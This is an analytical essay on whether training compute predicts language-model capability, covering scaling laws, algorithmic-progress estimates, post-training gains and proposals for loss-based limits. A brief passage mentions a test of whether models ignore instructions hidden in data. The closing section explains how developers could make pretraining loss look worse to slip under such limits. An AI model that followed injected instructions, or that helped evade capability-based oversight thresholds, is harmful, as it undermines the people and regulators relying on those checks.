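Test designers choose how capable a model must be before its scores start to rise, and they usually set that level just beyond the best models of the day. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, on which leading models had come close to full marks, with tasks difficult enough that two reference models scored below 70% on each. The best general-purpose model got 9.8% on the new test, and the best reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) got 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which give heavy weight to a model's worst tasks and so are lower than ordinary averages would be. Even allowing for this, models that had nearly reached full marks on the old test scored low on the new one.

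FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is harder still. When Epoch AI released the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The compute used in the largest known training run about doubled over those 14 months. On any of the curves above, that doubling could not have produced the rise by itself, so most of the rise must have come from changes in how developers train and run their models.

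### Families differ in what they get from compute

Training compute predicts test scores much better within a single family of models than across families. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that capture the most variation between models. One such average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three together captured about 97%.

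Within each family, this general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the variation (an R² above 0.9). This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems for any one family, because most have only three to five model sizes and a line easily fits so few points. But the same pattern appeared across many families, including BLOOM, BigScience's multilingual models, and StarCoder, a family trained on code.

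Each family has its own line, however:

ability = θ log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν depend on the training recipe. Ho and colleagues found similar differences even among generations of Llama. Ten times the compute added 0.46 to ability in the Llama 2 family but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain why. Knowing that a model was trained with 10^23 FLOP is therefore little help in predicting its ability unless somebody has already tested other models from the same recipe.

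Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting harder skills from general ability rather than compute. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed smooth S-curves on this scale, and the team could predict them using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B. (By 6ND, Llama 2 7B took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, near the middle of the claimed range.) They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores on agent tasks, which take several steps. This is good evidence that abilities rise together in an orderly way. But a developer can measure a model's general ability only after training it, so this method loses the main advantage of compute as a proxy, which is that it can be estimated before training.

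A chart in Burden and colleagues' study for the European Commission's research centre can't be used to locate a threshold in FLOP, because its compute values don't match the formula given for them. The chart seems to show ability rising at far lower compute, with Llama 3 models and DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen models plotted on an axis that ends near 10^22 FLOP. The caption gives 6ND as the basis for the estimates, but by that formula even Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study, took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so all the Llama models should be off the right-hand edge. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and is probably misplaced by a factor of several thousand.

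The ability scores don't depend on the axis and are still useful. Burden and colleagues measure a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The table shows each Llama model's average ability score alongside its training compute, recalculated with 6ND. Meta built the 11- and 90-billion-parameter models by adding image input to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so for these two the table gives the pretraining compute of the original text models.

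| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10^22 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.73 |

Ability rises by 1.0 between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter models, mostly above 10^24 FLOP, and then by only 0.1 for the next sixfold increase in compute. Burden and colleagues also observe that growth slows in the largest models. The differences between rows don't reflect compute alone, because Meta distilled the two smallest models from larger ones. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 4.40, well above Llama 3.1 405B, although pretraining a model of that size on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens takes less than a tenth of the compute.

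Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Even after they allowed for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to get the same result. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they needed 186 times as much. The claimed range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP is a factor of 100 wide, so differences in efficiency between models from the same company can span most of that range or exceed it.

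They also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this figure is less reliable. It comes from breaking down the scores of the top model in each period, Llama 2 70B at the start and GPT-4.5 at the end. They say compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. If that factor applies to these two models, GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is hard to believe because it is four times as much as GPT-6 Astra and eight times as much as Grok 4. An overestimate would attribute too much of GPT-4.5's score to compute and make the model look inefficient for its size, and they do find it inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Compute may still be the largest factor at the frontier, but its exact share depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published.

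Some of the apparent difference in efficiency comes from preparation for the test. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 53 models released before and after November 2023. For the same compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Developers had apparently started to include more exam-style questions in training. This isn't necessarily cheating, since the practice questions can differ from the real ones, but it means that two models with equal compute and equal knowledge can get different scores.

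### The best score a budget can buy

Models trained with equal compute differ so much that it may be more useful to look at the best of them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang et al., 2026) estimates the highest score that developers can realistically expect at each level of pretraining compute, using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and about 2,400 new ones. It fits an S-curve to the upper edge of the data rather than the middle.

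At 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and 54% on Level 5 of MATH, its hardest problems. Epoch AI measured 45% on Level 5 for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 38 times as much compute. The two teams may have run the test differently, but the comparison suggests how far a large model can fall below the limit for its compute.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether limits estimated from earlier models held for later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. The main exception was mathematics, where the limit kept rising, mostly for models with a lot of compute. A stable limit is a better basis for planning than an average. It also suggests that on some tests, new post-training methods mainly help more models reach scores that the best had already reached.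 But all of these models were open, and many were variants of the same few base models, so the limit is weaker evidence of what the leading companies can do in private.

The contrast between mathematics and knowledge is clearest among models of a fixed size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise comes from longer training, since a model of this size takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens and 10^24 FLOP to train on 13 trillion. But longer training could raise scores on both tests, and only the limit on MATH Level 5 came close to 100%. Size therefore seems to matter more for knowing facts than for working through a problem.

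Models might also score highly because they have already seen the questions. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, with results on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than their other scores implied, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15).

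For leading models, the release date can predict benchmark scores better than compute can. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Three methods used compute and three used the release date. Within each group, the methods either predicted the score directly or first predicted a measure of general ability and then used that to predict the score. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

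| Route from input to score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through ratings by human users | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through general ability, as in Ruan's method | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Few models set records, so these errors are uncertain. The release date probably works because it reflects both growing compute and improving methods. It works much less well for models behind the frontier, where a small model and a large one may come out in the same week. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all the models directly, the typical error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using the date. They still used the date to forecast the scores of later models, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

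### When larger models do worse

All of these methods assume that more compute raises scores, but on some tasks it lowers them. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of 99 entries, 11 showed the effect convincingly enough to win a prize, though none met the standard for the two larger prizes.

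In one winning task, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones more often correct it, probably because they are better at predicting the usual wording. Another task adds the word "not" to ordinary quiz questions, and larger models tend to answer the original question. In a third, the prompt describes several bets in which the wise choice happened to pay off, then one in which it did not. Larger models are more likely to judge the last bet by its result, a rule they wrongly infer from the examples. In each case, larger models are better at something, such as remembering text or finding patterns, that leads them to the wrong answer.

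Later models reversed some of these trends. When Google tested PaLM, whose largest version used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, performance on several of the tasks fell at first and then recovered as the models grew. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered nearly all of the questions about bets correctly, though it could still fail at copying a misspelled sentence. Another task tests whether models ignore an instruction hidden in text they are supposed to treat only as data. Models first got better at this and then worse as they grew. A forecaster who had only the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction both for the tasks where performance recovered and for the one where it later declined.

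The contest rewarded people for finding these tasks, so it can't show how common they are. Irregular trends are common on ordinary tasks too, but Lourie and colleagues found that some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. They compared two studies that had trained models on the same text and used some of the same benchmarks. As models improved, scores on CommonsenseQA rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend over a narrow range of loss, while the other found that scores improved over a wider range.

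## How much less compute does the same capability need each year?

Better methods and better training text let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. If that rate held for every kind of model, any gains seen between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in 2022 would appear between about 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP in 2026.

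### Putting a number on better methods

Ho and colleagues used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model, they had the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and perplexity on standard collections of Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. "The same performance" in their study therefore means predicting this text equally well. They left out post-training.

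They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and treated better methods as if they gave a developer extra parameters and extra text:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Fitting the equation gives the rates *a* and *b* that best explain why newer models have a lower loss than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and effective compute doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. For example, if better methods doubled the value of both a parameter and a token every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

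The researchers compared about 90 versions of this model. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Ho's later essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, keeps the central estimate at about threefold a year but, with updated data, gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Those bounds correspond to halving times of 20 months and 2 months.

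The interval is so wide mainly because good data are scarce. Few results date from before 2017, researchers did not always test their models on the same text, and many papers leave out details such as the number of parameters. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate far too high or too low, a criticism Ho's essay calls potentially devastating.

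The estimate also depends on the target chosen. In an earlier study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made methods look less important, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. If the target were hard enough, early models might not reach it with any amount of compute, and nearly all the progress would be attributed to better methods.

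### From 10^23 FLOP in 2022 to 2026

Suppose that a language model needed 10^23 FLOP to do something in 2022. Four years contain six halvings of 8 months each, and 2^6 = 64, so in 2026 the same performance should take

10^23 / 64 ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

At the fixed price used earlier, the cost falls from about $140,000 to about $2,200. The compute required is 6 × 10^19 FLOP with a halving time of 4.5 months and 10^22 FLOP with one of 14.3 months. Even at the slow end of the interval, the requirement falls from the middle of the claimed range to its bottom edge.

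Ho and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. Their rate implies that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, yet they never saw even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute in their data. They also say they have no compelling evidence that an extremely small model with every modern improvement can match a much larger old one.

MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, allows a partial check. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in 2025, five years after GPT-3. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to reach that score. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of two to five each year. Over five years that is a factor of about 30 to 3,000, and Ho's rate gives about 180, well within that range.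 The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before answering and may have used larger models to help train it.

This shows that developers get more from the same compute, but not that they can match GPT-3 with a sixty-fourth of its compute. The closest available test suggests that they couldn't in 2024. At Ho's rate of progress, matching GPT-3's MMLU score should have taken about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by then. The 28 smaller models in Du's 2024 study of loss thresholds were trained with up to 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and all stayed near chance. Du's team used one training recipe and divided the training text between English and Chinese, so other developers may have done better. But this result is what we would expect if progress had helped small models less than large ones.

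### Gains that grow with the size of the run

An improvement is scale-dependent if it saves a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25.

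In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. LSTMs were the dominant type of network in language modelling before the transformer. When the researchers removed improvements from a modern transformer one at a time, they found that most had saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the published gains from separate innovations overestimates what a developer gets from adopting them all.

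They then trained each design at a range of sizes. As compute grew, a modern transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 got better at almost the same rate, so those improvements save about the same share of compute at any scale. But the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and divided the total gain since 2012 as follows:

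| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and text, instead of Kaplan's | 3.7 |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages 2.1-fold a year. One estimate is that the total gain for a run of 10^16 FLOP could be as low as 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

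The figure of 352 is uncertain because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the estimate extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. But the breakdown raises a serious problem for the worked example, because the leading language models in 2022 were already transformers, so nobody starting from one of them could save another 352-fold by switching. Many developers could still switch to Chinchilla's split, but that saves only a few-fold. If Gundlach's accounting is right, a rate averaged over 2012 to 2023 includes a large one-off gain, and repeating it in the following years would require another change as important as the transformer.

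The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing else, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them widens with scale. The gain over an ordinary transformer of the same size stays at a constant factor of two.

Davidson thinks this distorts companies' internal estimates much less than it distorts long historical averages. A company can compare its new model with what last year's methods would have achieved, and compute may only have tripled since then. In his example, last year's methods would need 3.3 times as much compute to match the new model, and 2.5 times as much to match a smaller version of it trained with last year's compute. The difference is modest, but these numbers are also only illustrative, and Davidson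 is guessing at how companies measure their progress.

### Better text and longer training

Ho's method can't distinguish better training text from better use of the same text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain came from better text. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about, and companies that supply training data earn large revenues.

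For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, picked one public training recipe and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

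Using both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. This is much slower than Ho's rate. Patel and Han give several reasons, including that some improvements help only in larger runs. Many changes to model design are also meant to keep large runs from breaking down, which saves no compute in a small one. But the benefit of better text could shrink with scale, because poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb more of everything. Strict filtering may also leave too little text for a large run.

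Comparisons between published models also show how much training text can matter. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares Gopher, from 2021, with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two open model families from 2023. Gopher reaches the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. According to the comment, Gopher's published methods offer no obvious reason for this. DeepMind's private training text is a plausible explanation. This is only one benchmark, but the older model is more efficient on it, which a formula based on publication date can't capture.

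Small models trained on very large amounts of text can give a false impression of progress in training efficiency. Take a result that costs 10^23 FLOP with the best split between parameters and text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that split is a model with 29 billion parameters and 570 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.03. A model with 8 billion parameters can reach the same loss, but needs about 7 trillion tokens to do so:

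6 × (8 × 10^9) × (7.1 × 10^12) ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Judged by parameters alone, the model looks much more efficient because it is less than a third of the size, but training it took more than three times as much compute. Many developers use extra training compute to get a smaller model, and Patel and Han estimate that leading models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of text to parameters. Comparisons of training compute may therefore miss some of the efficiency gains since 2022, because developers have used them to make models cheaper to run.

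### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly use benchmarks instead of perplexity, and most are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects two that roughly agree with Ho's: Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold from a study of falling prices for open models.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how quickly the compute later developers need to reproduce an existing capability falls. This catch-up rate can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because newcomers can train on the outputs of earlier models. It is also more relevant to a claim about what models can do at 10^23 FLOP, since it tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score.

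Scher used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. But the slopes ranged from 2-fold, based on two models released five weeks apart, to 30,000-fold, based on six models released over seven months. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the high average. When Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, because newer models may be better prepared for the tests and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

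An Epoch AI essay gives an even more extreme example of how short periods can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month for a year, that gain would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho's best guess in the essay, counting all training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

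The table applies six of these rates to the worked example.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | 2026 equivalent of 10^23 FLOP in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, very small models | 1.57-fold | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1-fold | 5 × 10^21 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity | 2.8-fold | 1.6 × 10^21 |
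| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 8 × 10^19 |
| Epoch AI essay | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 10^19 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up on a benchmark index | 16-fold | 1.5 × 10^18 |

The results differ by a factor of 10,000 because small differences in the yearly rate compound over four years. The lower rows are hard to believe for models this small. A run of 10^19 FLOP costs about $14 at the fixed price, and in 2024 Du's models still scored no better than chance on MMLU after up to 900 times as much training. The high rates come mostly from much larger models and from a period when developers were rapidly adding reasoning. For ordinary pretraining of small models, a more cautious estimate is a 6-fold to 64-fold saving, which would put the 2026 equivalent between about 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP.

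### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a lead author on the 2020 scaling-law study, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. He concluded that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

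Anthropic's training compute may have grown little while its models improved. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, is right, these newer models used at most 2.8 times as much compute, and they are far more capable. This is better evidence of progress than a fitted trend because it compares models from one developer, though the starting point is still an outside estimate.

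According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by McCandlish, the figure includes post-training. But "most" models may not include the strongest, and McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model. The statement as reported also doesn't specify how Anthropic counts compute for a model that continues from an earlier model's pretraining, or the compute spent on larger models that helped train it. The loss curve that Kaplan published on the same day doesn't help outsiders work out any model's compute, because it plots loss against time.

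Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates of the sizes of leading models, replied to backslashN that he thinks the statement allows for Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The models below that threshold would then include several other versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8. Before the disclosure, Nesov had suggested in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that what was probably Mythos 5 used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which the new statement doesn't rule out.

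One sentence from Anthropic changed Nesov's estimate of Opus's training compute severalfold. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic for the 4.x models, but now thinks it more likely that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, about half as many chips and a smaller model. Outside estimates of this kind are based on prices and hardware, so they can change a lot when a developer discloses even a small detail.

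backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute it takes for dangerous abilities to appear. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

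### Larger runs with better methods

Developers have not used better methods to cut their spending on compute. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers and running experiments. Still, a company that finds a way to train the same model for a third of the cost can also train a better one for the original cost, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so.

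Training compute may still be useful for ranking models released at about the same time, even as the capability achievable with a fixed number of FLOP keeps rising. If the compute of leading models grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold, and raw compute accounts for about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that raw compute accounted for 60% to 95% of past gains in text prediction. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed, raw compute's share would fall to about 40%.

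Ranking models by training compute is less reliable the more developers differ in efficiency at a given moment, and they differ greatly. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between the more and less efficient models even after allowing for release period, which is equivalent to three and a half years of progress at Ho's rate. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A model trained with 100 times the compute of another from the same month should usually be better, but a threefold difference is weak evidence of which is better unless the same developer trained both.

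## What do reinforcement learning, distillation and inference compute add that the count misses?

Better methods explain part of why models trained with equal compute differ in ability, and much of the rest comes from what happens after pretraining. Developers train models further by rewarding correct results, train small models to imitate larger ones, let models reason for longer before they answer, and give them tools. A count of pretraining FLOP includes none of this, and even a count that covers post-training leaves out the computation and tools a model uses when answering.

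### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model writes several attempts at each task and the program scores them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the size of each correction depends on how an attempt's reward *r* compares with the rewards for the other attempts at the same task:

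advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model solves a problem in two of ten attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If all ten attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

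Reinforcement learning can produce large gains. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no worked examples in between. During reinforcement learning, its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers also grew much longer, because longer reasoning earned more rewards.

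### Equal loss, unequal ability

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so comparing the loss with the finished model's ability gives a rough idea of how much the later stages add. Until late 2026, outsiders had almost no such data for leading models. In November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

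Kaplan measured ability with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses a formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues that relates a model's score on a benchmark to the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so it can rate a model from any subset of the benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

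Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores. The table shows losses and scores from the two companies' charts, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for an October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

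| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own data) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

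GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining. Their losses mean that GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a 40.5% chance, and o3 gave it a 40.6% chance. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, a wider gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. GPT-4.5 predicted better than either, typically giving the correct token a 41.6% chance, but it scores 12 points below o3. The three Claude Sonnet models all have the same loss, but their scores rise by 10.5 points.

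This is strong evidence that post-training can greatly change a model's ability while its pretraining loss stays the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning taught them to do this well, but the extra inference compute also contributes to their scores.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same data that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. He cautions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that it changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with earlier models. GPT-4o and o3 split text the same way, so the change doesn't affect the comparison between them.

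Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in capability scores. Ability has therefore not tracked loss closely, since it rose while loss barely moved and then did not speed up to the same degree when loss began to fall much faster.

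In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how quickly open reasoning models improve when the pretrained models they are built on have the same perplexity. Their index scores rise 52% as fast as the best scores among open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. This suggests that about half of the progress of open models comes from something other than better prediction, though Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models.

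Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically.

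### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki bases his case for measuring loss on the view that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. Loss sums up the result in a single number, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a developer can measure it before starting reinforcement learning. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

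Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also considers it a much better guide to ability than total training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the recent fall came from larger runs.

But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, the first being that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

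A developer could also easily make its pretraining loss look worse. It might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. These changes need not harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Lowering a score on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

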